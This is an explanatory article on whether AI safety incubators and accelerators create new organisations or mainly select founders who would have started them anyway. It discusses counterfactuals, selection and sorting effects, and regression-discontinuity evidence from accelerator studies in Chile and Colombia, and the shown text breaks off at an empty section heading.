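# Do incubators create AI safety organisations or select ones that would exist anyway?

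## What do AI safety incubators do, and what would it mean to have created an organisation?

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Small nonprofits and companies do much of this work, such as testing AI models, building tools to monitor them and advising governments. Since about 2023, a growing number of programmes have aimed to help people found more of these organisations, and they tend to report their results by counting the organisations that come out of them.

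An *incubator* helps people start an organisation, often before they have a co-founder or a settled idea. An *accelerator* takes a cohort of young organisations through a short, fixed-length programme, which usually ends in a pitch to funders. A *research fellowship* pays someone to work on a research project for some months, usually under a mentor, and a few fellows later found organisations. All of these are *field-building programmes*, a term that also covers courses and anything else meant to add people or organisations to AI safety. People use these terms loosely. For example, the *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists Seldon as an incubator, though Seldon's founders call it an accelerator.

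### What the programmes supply

The first thing a would-be founder may lack is a co-founder. Entrepreneurs First, an investor that backs individuals before they have a company, assesses applicants individually, brings them together full-time and says that 80% find a co-founder within eight weeks. In 2024 it announced a London stream for "def/acc" (defensive acceleration), meaning technology that protects against threats such as pandemics, cybercrime and powerful AI.

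The newest matching programme is a two-week sprint in San Francisco run by AI Safety Founders, a community for people building in the field. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026), written by one of the organisers, describes how the team won funding and, with nothing yet designed, decided to launch a week later. The first two days brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. Emails to hand-picked people then filled 30 places, and the team turned some strong applicants away. BlueDot, best known for its AI safety courses, runs an *Incubator Week* that instead asks applicants to bring a friend or colleague and spend five days finding out whether they should found something together.

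Incubators fund organisations in several ways. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) offered participants in the def/acc stream a stipend for 12 weeks of living costs in return for an option to invest afterwards. The investment would be $125,000 for 8% of the company, plus $125,000 as a SAFE, a contract that converts into shares at a later funding round. Seldon Labs invests at the start in the companies it admits. BlueDot makes grants and takes no share of the organisation. Halcyon Futures, which is both a nonprofit and a venture capital firm, makes grants and investments. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that it helped founders launch more than 20 organisations and companies in two years.

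Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organisations, runs a Founders Residency that offers desks, help with hiring, a staff member assigned to each team and introductions to funders who make grants of $250,000 and up. It gives founders no money or curriculum. The argument for the residency is that people who work near each other pick up things that nobody writes down. The venture firm Fifty Years runs 5050, a programme that mainly offers teaching. Its weekly workshops cover hiring, fundraising and choosing a co-founder, and take three or four hours, so participants can keep a job or continue a PhD. For the programme's AI track, *Build an Aligned AI Future* lists five companies that Fifty Years would like someone to start, including one that secures data centres and one that oversees groups of AI agents.

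Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator, combines several of these services. Its pilot let participants test their fit with possible co-founders and gave them mentors, a stipend on request and access to a circle of seed funders. Nearly every programme also sets a deadline. BlueDot's plan for an early incubator week had participants modelling threats on Monday and pitching for money on Friday. Seldon Lab closed its second batch on 16 April 2026 with a demo day, an afternoon of pitches to investors and others.

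The table gives the latest intake and terms that each programme has published, as of early December 2026.

| Programme | Whom it takes | Length and place | Intake | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Researchers, engineers and generalists who want a co-founder | Planned pilot: three months, two of them in London | 11 organisations in the pilot; several programmes a year planned from 2026 | Stipend on request, access to seed funders |
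| Constellation Founders Residency | Founders who have settled on what to build | Berkeley, 11 January to 2 July 2027 | 3 to 6 teams | No fee, no funding, no equity |
| Seldon Lab | Very young companies in AI security and assurance | San Francisco, January to April 2026 | 6 teams | Investment at the start |
| Halcyon Futures | Leaders from business, policy and academia | – | – | Grants and investments |
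| BlueDot Incubator Week | Pairs of possible co-founders | Five days, San Francisco | 50 people across past cohorts | Expenses paid; grants up to $200,000 |
| Fifty Years 5050, AI track | Researchers and engineers, with or without an idea | 13 weeks; US and UK cohorts in autumn 2025 | A further cohort announced for March 2026 | Free, no equity |
| Entrepreneurs First def/acc | Individuals, and a very few existing teams | Two periods of 12 weeks, from September 2024 | A "small" cohort; no separate stream on the current programme list | Stipend, then investment for equity |
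| AI Safety Founders sprint | People looking for a co-founder | Two weeks, San Francisco, December 2026 | 30 people | – |

### Founders who come out of fellowships

A list of incubators would miss much of the support available to founders, because research fellowships offer it too. MATS, the largest research fellowship in technical AI safety, pays fellows $1,250 a week for 12 weeks of research under a mentor, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Most people join it to become researchers. But McCormick and a Halcyon colleague mentor a stream there for building products and organisations. They are looking for fellows with rough ideas and a habit of building, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. MATS also runs a salaried residency of 6 to 24 months with an Incubation track, which can lead to a new organisation. Constellation's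 Astra Fellowship is open to founders as well as people moving into AI safety jobs.

The same thing happens in policy. GovAI, a research institute, offers a year's salary and $150,000 of seed funding to people who want to start a project in AI governance or safety (*Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, 2026). As evidence that alumni of its earlier programmes start organisations, it names Trajectory Labs and the Safe AI Forum.

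A founder may take a course, then a fellowship, then join an incubator, and each programme can list the resulting organisation. Some programmes are designed to follow others. BlueDot recruited for its early incubator weeks from its own courses, which it called "our feeders". Constellation wants founders who have already tested their plan, "often through other programs or fellowships", and lets them attend other incubators during the residency. Adding up the totals that programmes publish would count some organisations more than once. A shared register could fix the double counting, but even if each organisation had passed through only one programme, it would be harder to establish whether it would have existed anyway.

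### The counterfactual

Whether a programme created an organisation depends on a comparison with something that did not happen. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people or organisation without the programme. For a team $i$, write $Y_i(1)$ for the outcome if it takes part and $Y_i(0)$ for the outcome if it does not. If the outcome is simply "an organisation exists three years later", each is either 1 or 0. The *treatment effect* on that team is

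$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

When a programme counts its organisations, it measures only what happened with the programme in place. Nobody can observe whether a team that took part would have created its organisation anyway, so this has to be estimated from similar teams or from the founders' own guesses.

Some of those guesses are quite specific. Niccolo Cymbalist, who took part in 5050 and now builds autonomous sailing boats, puts his chance of starting a company before the programme at about 10%. If that is right, the programme deserves credit for roughly 90% of a company. But he gave the estimate in retrospect, and Fifty Years chose to publish it next to its statement that many of the 78 companies its alumni started "wouldn't exist without 5050".

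A team "without the programme" may still get help elsewhere. One that Seldon rejects in 2026 can try BlueDot or Halcyon, or go straight to a funder. The programmes also share people. Seldon's two founders, for example, co-hosted a matching event for AI Safety Founders, with BlueDot among the sponsors. The more programmes there are, the more often a strong team could have joined a different one, and the less any single programme adds, although all of them together could still matter a great deal. A funder deciding whether to renew one incubator is therefore asking what would happen if the others remained, while a funder deciding whether the field needs incubators at all is asking what would happen if there were none.

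### Four effects behind one headline

A programme may have *caused* a team to found an organisation that would not otherwise exist. It may have *brought the founding forward*, if the same people would have started the same organisation later anyway. It may have made the organisation *better* without affecting whether or when it began, for instance by steering it to a more useful problem or away from a bad hire. Or it may have changed nothing.

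In a hypothetical cohort of ten teams, every team launches an organisation at the end of the programme. All ten organisations are still running three years later, which makes 30 organisation-years of work. The programme announces "ten organisations launched". Each of the following four histories would make that announcement true.

| What the programme did | The same ten teams without it | Gain over three years |
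|---|---|---|
| Caused the foundings | None founds anything | 10 organisations, 30 organisation-years |
| Brought them forward | All ten launch nine months later | No extra organisations in the end, 7.5 organisation-years |
| Made them better | All ten launch on the same day, but AI companies use the tools of three instead of six | No extra organisations, three more whose tools are in use |
| Changed nothing | All ten launch on the same day and do equally well | None |

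Real cohorts will be mixtures. If the programme's headline count is ten organisations, but it caused only two of the foundings, brought three forward by nine months, improved two and had no effect on the other three, it created two organisations and added 8.25 organisation-years out of 30.

Whether an incubator caused an organisation to be founded or only sped up its founding depends on the period considered. If a team would otherwise have started four years later, the incubator caused the founding over a three-year window but only sped it up over a ten-year one. For people who expect the decisive period for AI to be short, a long enough delay is as bad as no organisation at all. It still helps to ask founders about the two effects separately. Catalyze Impact does not quite separate them when it reports that its programme "either enabled the founding" of participants' organisations or sped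 them up by 11 months on average. Without the number of organisations in each group, this could describe a programme that caused nearly all of its organisations to be founded or one that caused hardly any.

An exchange on the funding site Manifund shows how easily an incubator's different effects can be confused. Commenting on Seldon's request for money for its second batch, Charbel-Raphael Segerie quoted the list of companies from the first and asked, "What was the counterfactual impact?" Esben Kran, one of Seldon's founders, replied that Seldon had blocked an investor who, in his estimate, might have had a 40% chance of wrecking a company's mission two years later. He also said that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of investment that the companies would not otherwise have had, and that it had helped with hiring and changes of business model. This answer is more useful than a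 count of companies, but it doesn't include any company that Seldon caused to be founded. If every claim is right, Seldon belongs mostly in the third row of the table.

A count of new organisations can also miss the benefit of helping people decide not to found one. BlueDot presents its week as a way to find out whether founding is for you, and Cymbalist says of 5050 that "they'll tell you if it's a bad idea". A pair who learn in five days that they should not work together, and go back to useful jobs, may have saved a funder a wasted grant, but they would be counted as a failure.

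### What a funder would do with the answer

A funder who wants more AI safety organisations can pay for an incubator or fund founders directly. Direct funding is available at some scale. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, addresses would-be founders directly in *Project Tailwind*, its call for ambitious AI safety initiatives.

Suppose a funder with $2 million can either pay for the invented cohort or make ten direct grants of $200,000. The cohort would use $1 million for staff, space and teaching, and give $100,000 to each of its ten teams. If the programme causes all ten foundings, each new organisation costs $200,000, and direct grants would not have reached these people because they would have had nothing to apply with. If it brings ten foundings forward by nine months, each extra organisation-year costs about $267,000, and the comparison depends on what was delaying the teams. A grant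 fixes a shortage of money just as fast, but does little for someone who has not met a co-founder. If the programme only makes organisations better, the funder has to ask whether its advice and introductions are worth more to a team than a second $100,000.

In the fourth case the incubator is a waste, but direct grants to the same ten teams might be too. Teams that would have launched on the same day and done equally well without the incubator would have found funding elsewhere, so a grant to them mostly frees up another funder's budget. A comparison between an incubator and direct grants should therefore also account for what would have happened without the grants, rather than idealise their effect.

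The point at which a programme admits people limits which of these cases can apply. Constellation takes founders who already have a plan and, it expects, usually some funding. It can hardly cause many foundings, but it may keep some organisations alive or make them much better, and it asks applicants to show that six months in the building "would materially change what the organization can do". 5050 admits people earlier, and Fifty Years says that most participants were unsure about entrepreneurship and applied only because a friend or labmate had recommended the programme. If that description is accurate, these are the people for whom an incubator has the clearest advantage over a grant, because they would rarely answer a call for founders.

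Even an early-stage programme selects the people who seem most likely to build something. BlueDot accepts people with no idea for an organisation, but wants them to be ready to leave their current work if the week goes well. Someone who meets that condition may already have been close to founding an organisation, and this selection effect can make a programme look effective regardless of what it contributes.

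## Why would graduates do better even if the programme did nothing?

Even slight skill at picking applicants is enough to put a programme's graduates ahead of the people it turned away.

### Splitting the gap

Suppose that two years after an incubator picks its cohort, 80% of the teams it admitted are operating, against 30% of the teams it rejected. To find out how much of this 50-percentage-point gap the incubator caused, we would need to know how many of the admitted teams would be operating if it had rejected them. If 65% would be, the treatment effect is 15 points, from 65% to 80%. The other 35 points, from 30% to 65%, are the *selection effect*, which would exist without any programme.

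Write $A$ for the admitted teams, $R$ for the rejected ones and $E$ for an average. With $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ as before, for a team's outcome with and without the programme,

$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)\mid A]-E[Y(0)\mid R]}_{\text{observed gap: }50}=\underbrace{E[Y(1)\mid A]-E[Y(0)\mid A]}_{\text{treatment effect: }15}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid A]-E[Y(0)\mid R]}_{\text{selection effect: }35}$$

The incubator can look up the 80% and the 30%, but not the 65% its teams would have reached alone. The 65% is subtracted once and added once on the right-hand side, so it cancels out, and the observed gap would be 50 points whatever its value. A useless programme whose teams would have reached 80% alone would publish the same figures, as would a harmful one whose teams would have reached 90%.

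Comparing graduates with the general population is worse, because people who apply are already unusual. McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* studied YouWiN!, a Nigerian business plan competition with almost 24,000 applicants. Of those applicants, 52% had a university education, compared with 5.5% of young Nigerians.

### How little skill selection needs

A programme doesn't need to be good at selection for this to matter. Suppose it scores 1,000 applicants, and the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later success. That is weak: the score accounts for only 9% of the variation in outcomes (0.3 squared). The programme admits the top 5%. If scores follow a bell curve, those 50 applicants average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on the score, and their expected advantage in later success is

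$$0.3 \times 2.06 \approx 0.6 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

If underlying success also follows a bell curve, and 30% of the whole pool would be running an organisation two years later without help, then about 54% of the top 50 would be running one, compared with about 29% of the 950 rejected applicants. A programme that did nothing could therefore report a gap of 25 points. With a correlation of about 0.4, selection could produce all 35 points in the first example.

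The advantage also grows as a programme becomes more popular. If the same programme had admitted 20% of its applicants, about 46% of those admitted would have been operating two years later. Tightening admissions to 5% would raise that figure to 54%, even if the teaching stayed the same.

### Founders choose programmes too

Even a programme that picked applicants at random could get a strong cohort if the best founders were the ones who applied. Founders compare programmes by reputation, and a team with several offers will often take the most prestigious. As a result, better founders and better programmes choose each other, which is called *sorting*.

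Sørensen (2007), in *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, used US venture capital data from 1975 to 1995 to study why companies with more experienced investors were more likely to go public. Experienced investors might give better help, or they might get better companies to begin with, which is called sorting. Sørensen separated the two effects by modelling a market in which investors and companies each look for the best partner they can get. In such a market, a company's investor depends partly on who else is looking. A middling company may get an experienced investor when few good companies are raising money, but not in a stronger year. If a company's competitors affect its prospects only by changing which investor it gets, this variation can be used to estimate the investor's influence. Sørensen found that both explanations were right, but that sorting was almost twice as important as the investors'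 influence. Attributing the whole difference to experienced investors would therefore overstate their influence almost threefold.

Sorting might even begin with luck. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) found that for each additional company to go public among a venture capital firm's first ten investments, its later investments go public at a rate up to 8% higher, though the effect fades. If founders seek out investors with a famous success, an incubator with one lucky success in its first cohort could attract better applicants for years. *Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) also found some evidence of sorting among leading accelerators, as well as real benefits from some of them.

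Selective colleges raise the same problem, and economists have much more data on them. *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) studied 14,238 full-time workers who had entered one of 30 American colleges in 1976. It measured a college's selectivity by its students' average score on the SAT, an admissions test. After controlling for things like a student's own SAT score, high school class rank and family income, it found that students from colleges with averages 100 points higher earned about 7.6% more in 1995.

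But admissions officers also read essays and references, which the economists could not see. Dale and Krueger therefore grouped students who had received the same pattern of acceptances and rejections from similarly selective colleges. Within each group, they compared students who chose a more selective college with those who chose a less selective one. The estimated advantage of the more selective college was −1.6%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

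Their other method controlled for the colleges each student had applied to. Again, the selectivity of the college attended made almost no difference to earnings. But students who applied to colleges with average scores 100 points higher earned about 9% more, whichever college they attended. Dale and Krueger suggest that where students apply reveals something about their ability. If the same is true of founders, a team that applied to three selective incubators and got into none may be a better comparison for the admitted teams than the average rejected team.

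This doesn't prove that selective colleges are useless, because students who turn one down may have good reasons. Dale and Krueger give the example of a future engineer who would do at least as well at Penn State as at Williams, which has no engineering major. Their follow-up using government earnings records, *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career* (2011), again found returns mostly indistinguishable from zero, but they remained large for black and Hispanic students and for those with less-educated parents.

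A programme can also have a small average effect but a large effect on top outcomes. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, found that attending one of twelve elite private colleges instead of a leading public one raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. Their 2023 working paper reports only a small effect on average earnings. An incubator could have a similar pattern of effects if one or two organisations in a cohort do most of the good, and a study of average outcomes would then miss most of its value.

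### Failures that go missing

The examples so far have assumed that somebody followed up every team. People outside a programme can often see only its alumni page, which may leave out organisations that closed. If an incubator has admitted 40 teams and 24 are still operating, the true survival rate is 60%. But if its website omits 12 of the 16 that failed, a visitor will count 24 survivors out of 28, or 86%. This could happen without any dishonesty if someone was just removing dead links.

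Rejected teams can go missing too, which can make them look less successful than they are. In the Nigerian competition, researchers lost track of non-winners somewhat more often than winners. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, used the commercial database PitchBook to follow thousands of start-ups that one Chicago venture capital firm had considered. If they could not find a company there, they assumed that it had raised no venture capital and counted it as not surviving. This rule is sensible for companies seeking venture capital but would be a bad one for AI safety, where a rejected team might become a small grant-funded nonprofit that never appears in such a database. Someone who took graduates from an alumni page and looked up rejected teams in PitchBook would overstate the graduates' success and understate that of the rejected teams.

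The age of the teams matters too. McKenzie and Sansone cite research finding that more than a quarter of small businesses in developing countries close within their first year. An accelerator that takes only year-old organisations has already excluded any that closed that early, so comparing its graduates with brand-new teams would overstate its effect.

### Can selectors pick winners?

The size of the selection effect depends partly on how well selectors can predict success. The Nigerian competition was a demanding test of this. After a first screening and a four-day training course, applicants submitted business plans averaging 13,000 words. Trained judges who didn't know who had written the plans spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical one and scored each out of 100. McKenzie and Sansone then compared the scores with how the businesses were doing three years later.

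Among applicants who did not win a grant, those with higher scores were no more likely to have a surviving business, and had no more employees, sales or profits. Winners with higher scores had slightly more employees, but the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the grants. The tenth of plans that judges scored highest included only 13% to 16% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits. Random picks would have included 10%, so in test groups with about 21 top firms each, the judges identified roughly one more. Statistical models given hundreds of facts about each applicant typically identified about 20%.

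However, all these applicants had already passed the first screening, which probably removed many of the weakest. Jang and Kaplan's data cover a wider range of quality. The Chicago firm considered more than 8,000 young companies, analysed 366 in detail and invested in 114. The table excludes companies outside the firm's home region, the American Midwest.

| What the investor did | Later raised at least $1 million | Later raised at least $10 million |
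|---|---|---|
| Passed without detailed analysis | 24% | 7% |
| Analysed, then declined | 61% | 15% |
| Analysed and invested | 88% | 32% |

The middle row is the most useful. These companies received no money from the firm, yet they were 37 percentage points more likely to raise $1 million than those it had dismissed earlier. Some may have benefited from the scrutiny, but selection probably explains most of the gap. Even a quick first look can separate groups with very different prospects, although it leaves much uncertainty about any one company.

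But money raised can make an investor's judgement look better than it is, because other investors may share the same tastes. Lyonnet and Stern (2025) found in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* that French venture capitalists gave too much weight to founders being male, having attended an elite school and being based in Paris. These traits were correlated with success, but less strongly than the investors' choices implied. If an AI safety incubator and the field's funders favour the same kind of founder, the incubator's cohorts will raise more money than the teams it rejected, even if the cohorts' work is no better.

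How well experts can predict which ventures will succeed also seems to depend on the field. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, had 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives judge 537 ventures from short written summaries. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. An earlier version of the study reports no evidence that they could do this for consumer web and enterprise software. AI safety start-ups that sell monitoring or testing tools look more like the software companies, though some also depend on research that an expert could assess.

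The evidence from AI safety itself is thin. LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes ratings from an anonymous senior researcher who had met 60 junior people already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each person had seemed when they first met and how promising they seemed now. The average rating rose by 0.05 points, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now looked most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

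We can't tell from these numbers how strongly the early ratings predicted the later ones, because that also depends on how spread out the ratings were. The researcher mostly gave scores between 5 and 8. If those four scores were equally common at both dates, the correlation would be about 0.25. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead, it would be 0.58. The researcher also reconstructed the early ratings from memory, and knowing how people turned out may have made them look more accurate than they were. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore plausible for AI safety, but one person's recollections aren't enough to establish it.

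### Why weak prediction helps with measurement

If selectors struggle to tell similar applicants apart, those who just miss a place should be much like those who just get one. In the invented pool of 1,000, where scores have a correlation of 0.3 with success, the 50 admitted applicants would do better than the 950 rejects by an average of 0.65 standard deviations even if the programme did nothing. Their advantage over the 50 highest-scoring rejects is only 0.18, and the lowest 25 admitted have an advantage of just 0.08 over the highest 25 rejected. If scores predicted success perfectly, that last advantage would rise to 0.25.

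Researchers use *near-miss comparisons* to separate a programme's effect from its selection of stronger applicants. One such method, *regression discontinuity*, estimates the jump in outcomes at an admission cut-off. With 25 teams on each side, the estimate is noisy, and it provides little evidence about the programme's effect on the strongest applicants.

The score also has to reflect what selectors know. If they admit someone because of an impressive interview but leave the recorded score unchanged, applicants with nearly identical scores may have quite different prospects. Chetty and colleagues checked for this among students on college waiting lists. If the students one college eventually admitted were stronger, other elite colleges should have preferred them too. The other colleges showed no such preference, which suggests that the final choice depended on things like whether the orchestra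 needed a particular instrument. AI safety incubators with overlapping applicants could run the same check, as long as each made its decisions without knowing whom the others had admitted.

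## What happens to ventures just above and just below the admission cut-off?

Regression discontinuity uses the similarity of teams around an admission cut-off to estimate a treatment effect without a randomised trial.

### How the method works

Suppose an incubator scores each applicant out of 100 and admits those with 70 or more. Two years later, an analyst checks which teams are operating and fits one line to the share of teams operating at each score below 70 and another to the share at each score from 70 up. Both lines will probably slope upwards, because teams with better scores tend to do better anyway. If the lower line reaches 40% at a score of 70 and the upper line starts at 55%, the estimated effect of clearing the cut-off is 15 percentage points.

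For a team $i$ with score $S_i$ and a cut-off at $c$, let $\text{Above}_i$ be 1 if the team cleared the cut-off and 0 if it did not. The two lines are then

$$Y_i=\alpha+\tau\,\text{Above}_i+\beta(S_i-c)+\gamma\,\text{Above}_i\,(S_i-c)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the height of the lower line at the cut-off, $\beta$ is its slope, $\gamma$ lets the upper line have a different slope, $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the team, and $\tau$ is the jump.

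Real programmes bend their own rules. Some teams above the line turn down their place, and staff let in a few from below. If clearing the line raises the chance of taking part from 20% to 80%, it decides the matter for only 60% of the teams near it, and those teams must account for the whole 15-point jump. The effect on them is therefore

$$\frac{\text{jump in outcome}}{\text{jump in participation}}=\frac{15}{0.6}=25\text{ points.}$$

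This version is called a fuzzy regression discontinuity. The division also magnifies any error in the top number, so the estimate is very noisy when staff often ignore the cut-off.

This comparison depends on the teams just above and just below the cut-off being alike. A judge who wants to help a friend might raise a 69 to the cut-off score of 70. If that happened often, unusually many teams would score just above the cut-off and few just below, so analysts check for this pattern. They also run the same regression on facts from before the programme, such as the founder's age or money already raised. The programme can't have affected these, so a jump at the cut-off suggests that the groups differed from the start. Analysts also try narrower ranges of scores, and curves instead of straight lines, to see whether the result stays similar.

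Even a perfect result is a *local effect*, meaning that it applies only to teams that scored about 70. A team that scored 95 might gain much less from the programme, or much more.

### Two cut-offs in Chile

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) applies this method to Start-Up Chile, an accelerator that the Chilean government launched in 2010 to attract founders from around the world. Participants moved to Chile for six months, received shared office space and about $40,000, and gave up no equity. The study covers seven cohorts, with 3,258 applicants and 616 participants.

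Three to five randomly assigned judges scored each application, and a private company averaged the scores and ranked the applicants. The government fixed the number of places in advance, normally at 100, which set the first cut-off, for funding and office space ("basic services" in the paper). Officials did not follow the ranking strictly, because they preferred very young ventures in sectors new to Chile, and some founders declined their offers. Among the 682 applicants within 50 places of the cut-off, ranking above it raised the chance of taking part by 30 percentage points.

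From the fourth cohort onwards, participants could also compete for a place in an "entrepreneurship school", and 59 of the 276 ventures that competed won one. Judges scored each venture's five-minute pitch out of 5. Staff generally rejected those below 3.6, though this was never a formal rule. The school admitted 8% of ventures that scored between 3.1 and 3.5, and 54% of those between 3.6 and 4.0. The winners had monthly half-hour meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts to set goals and report on their progress. They also represented the programme at public events, met its prominent visitors and appeared on its website.

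Ventures on both sides of the second cut-off therefore had funding and desk space, so comparing them estimates what schooling adds to these basic services. Comparing ventures on either side of the first cut-off estimates the effect of basic services without schooling.

Start-Up Chile had not followed up the applicants it rejected, so the researchers searched for all 3,258 ventures on LinkedIn, Facebook and CB Insights, a database of young companies and their funding. The table compares the simple gap between participants and everyone else with the estimate at the cut-off. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true value should usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate.

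| Outcome found online | Basic services: simple gap | Basic services: at the cut-off | Schooling: simple gap | Schooling: at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised outside capital, points | 6.2 (1.1) | −0.5 (8.9) | 9.1 (5.2) | 21.0 (11.8) |
| Has a CB Insights profile, points | 30.5 (2.1) | −3.7 (23.3) | 10.0 (7.1) | 8.7 (18.3) |
| Employees | 0.7 (0.1) | −1.7 (1.3) | 0.4 (0.4) | 2.0 (1.1) |

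Participants in the basic programme clearly did better than other applicants, but the advantage disappears at the cut-off. Selection may explain most of the gap, or basic services may help strong ventures but not marginal ones. For schooling, the estimates for capital and employees are larger at the cut-off than in the simple comparison, while the estimate for having a CB Insights profile is slightly smaller. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee conclude that schooling combined with basic services improved performance, but they found no evidence that basic services alone did. They suggest that ventures near the 3.6 mark benefited especially from schooling because they had more to learn than the strongest ventures.

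The paper also reports that schooling tripled the money ventures raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled their number of employees. Both multiples look like mistakes. The estimate for money is 3.03 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean a roughly twentyfold increase, though no single multiple describes the change well because most ventures had raised nothing. The estimate for employees seems to be a count, which would mean two more employees rather than twice as many.

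### How much weight can the Chilean result bear?

The finding about basic services is much less certain than "no effect" suggests. The estimate for raising capital is compatible with anything from a fall of 18 percentage points to a rise of 17, a wide range given that only 2.6% of all applicants had raised any. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee argue that they had enough data for most of their tests. But they calculated how many ventures they would need to detect effects as large as their own estimates, one of which is a 43-point rise in survival that few people would expect from desk space and $40,000.

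The contrast between schooling and basic services is also uncertain. The two estimates for raising capital differ by 21.5 points, with a standard error of about 15 if their errors are independent, so chance could explain the difference.

The schooling result passes several checks. The researchers found no pile-up of scores above 3.6, and founders learned who the judges were only minutes before pitching. Ventures just above the line were more likely to have raised money before the programme, which could bias the comparison, but that money came from sources like family and friends, and controlling for it barely changed the results. The estimate for raising capital is still fragile, because removing any one of nine particular ventures makes it statistically insignificant even at the lenient 10% level.

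In a later survey, which 145 of the 276 pitch competitors answered, schooling appeared to raise the chance of securing funding by 46 percentage points, with a standard error of 20. Among ventures that scored within one point of the cut-off, the estimate fell to 22 percentage points, with a standard error of 30, while the estimated effect on the online measure rose from 21 to 31 points. This narrower range still covered 248 of the 276 ventures, so the comparison is only loosely limited to ventures near the cut-off.

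One of the paper's checks casts more doubt on its result than the paper suggests. If schooling caused the jump at 3.6, ventures that never received schooling shouldn't show one. But after accounting for scores, unschooled ventures above the line were 12 points more likely to have raised capital than those below, close to the 11-point jump among all competitors. Only about 28 unschooled ventures scored above the line, and the 12-point estimate has a standard error of 10, so it may well be chance. Still, the check doesn't rule out that something other than schooling separated ventures above the line from those below.

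The online outcomes are also crude. The study counts a venture as having survived if it has a CB Insights profile. Among the 145 competitors who answered the later survey, this measure had a correlation of −0.02 with whether founders said their start-up was still active, so it was essentially uninformative about survival in that group. An earlier survey asked all applicants directly, but only 9% replied. Just 5 non-participants within 50 places of the first cut-off replied, compared with 36 participants.

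Start-Up Chile's applicants were about 30 years old on average, and 56% of their ventures were less than six months old, which is fairly close to the people an AI safety incubator might attract. The scheme differs from most AI safety programmes in that its judges also considered what a venture would do for Chile's entrepreneurial community. *The Multi-Dimensional Impacts of Business Accelerators* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Hmaddi, 2022) reviewed 81 academic articles and reports and found that accelerators with government or corporate sponsors tend to have smaller effects than those run by investors. Hallen, Cohen and Bingham's study of leading private accelerators is a better guide to investor-run programmes. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research.

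In the Chilean study, only 2% of rejected applicants found funding from another accelerator, so the study came close to comparing the programme with no programme at all. An AI safety study might lack this advantage, because a team rejected by one AI safety incubator can try several others.

### Generous judges as a source of luck

A second study compares teams further from a cut-off as well as those near it. González-Uribe and Reyes (2020), in *Identifying and Boosting “Gazelles”*, studied the first cohort of ValleE, an accelerator in Cali, Colombia. "Gazelles" are young firms that grow very fast. Over three months in 2015, ValleE offered participants about 100 hours of standard business training, individual advice from senior executives and programme staff, and publicity, but no cash.

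Staff first removed applicants with little prospect of fast growth, leaving 135. Three judges, drawn at random from a pool of 50, scored each business plan. ValleE admitted the 35 applicants with the highest average scores, and all of them took part.

Some judges were simply more generous than others. A mediocre plan might get 0.7 out of 1 from one judge and 0.4 from another. Because each plan had three judges and each judge read about eight plans, the researchers could separate the two influences on a score:

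$$\text{score}_{ij}=q_i+g_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of plan $i$ as judges in general saw it, $g_j$ is the generosity of judge $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. Two equally good applicants could have different chances of admission because one had more generous judges. For plans of the same quality, a panel 0.1 more generous raised the chance of admission by about 30 percentage points.

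Drawing a generous panel by luck raises an applicant's chance of admission but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers compared the later results of applicants who had generous and strict panels, and attributed the difference to their different chances of admission. This method assumes that generous judges affect a business only by getting it admitted, which is plausible because applicants never learned their scores or who had judged them.

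ValleE raised participants' annual revenue by about $20,000 over the first three years, according to González-Uribe and Reyes, which is 166% of rejected applicants' average revenue. But the whole gain came from strong participants, who grew much faster than similar applicants rejected by strict judges. Weak applicants admitted by generous judges did no better than similar ones who were rejected.

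If this is right, an accelerator's support works partly because the accelerator selects well. A strong cohort would have done well anyway but may also benefit most from the support, so a large selection effect is no evidence that the treatment effect is small. A regression discontinuity, which measures the effect only near the cut-off, could therefore miss much of a programme's value.

The evidence comes from only one cohort of 35 participants, and González-Uribe and Reyes expect it to apply mainly to similar programmes in developing countries with good staff and mentors. They found larger effects for founders who had asked for strategic advice than for those who had asked for standard training. In their survey of participants, 74% said that advice and visibility had added the most value, while 8% said the training had.

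A later experiment with more than 300 Colombian entrepreneurs also suggests that the right support depends on the venture. In *Accelerating Growth*, Gonzalez-Uribe, Leatherbee and Reyes Ortega (2024) randomly assigned them to training in either efficient operations or exploring opportunities and building networks. On average, sales grew 18% faster with the operations training, but high-potential ventures grew 43% faster with the training in opportunities and networks. These figures compare the two kinds of training, so they don't show how either compares with no training.

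### What happened to the employees

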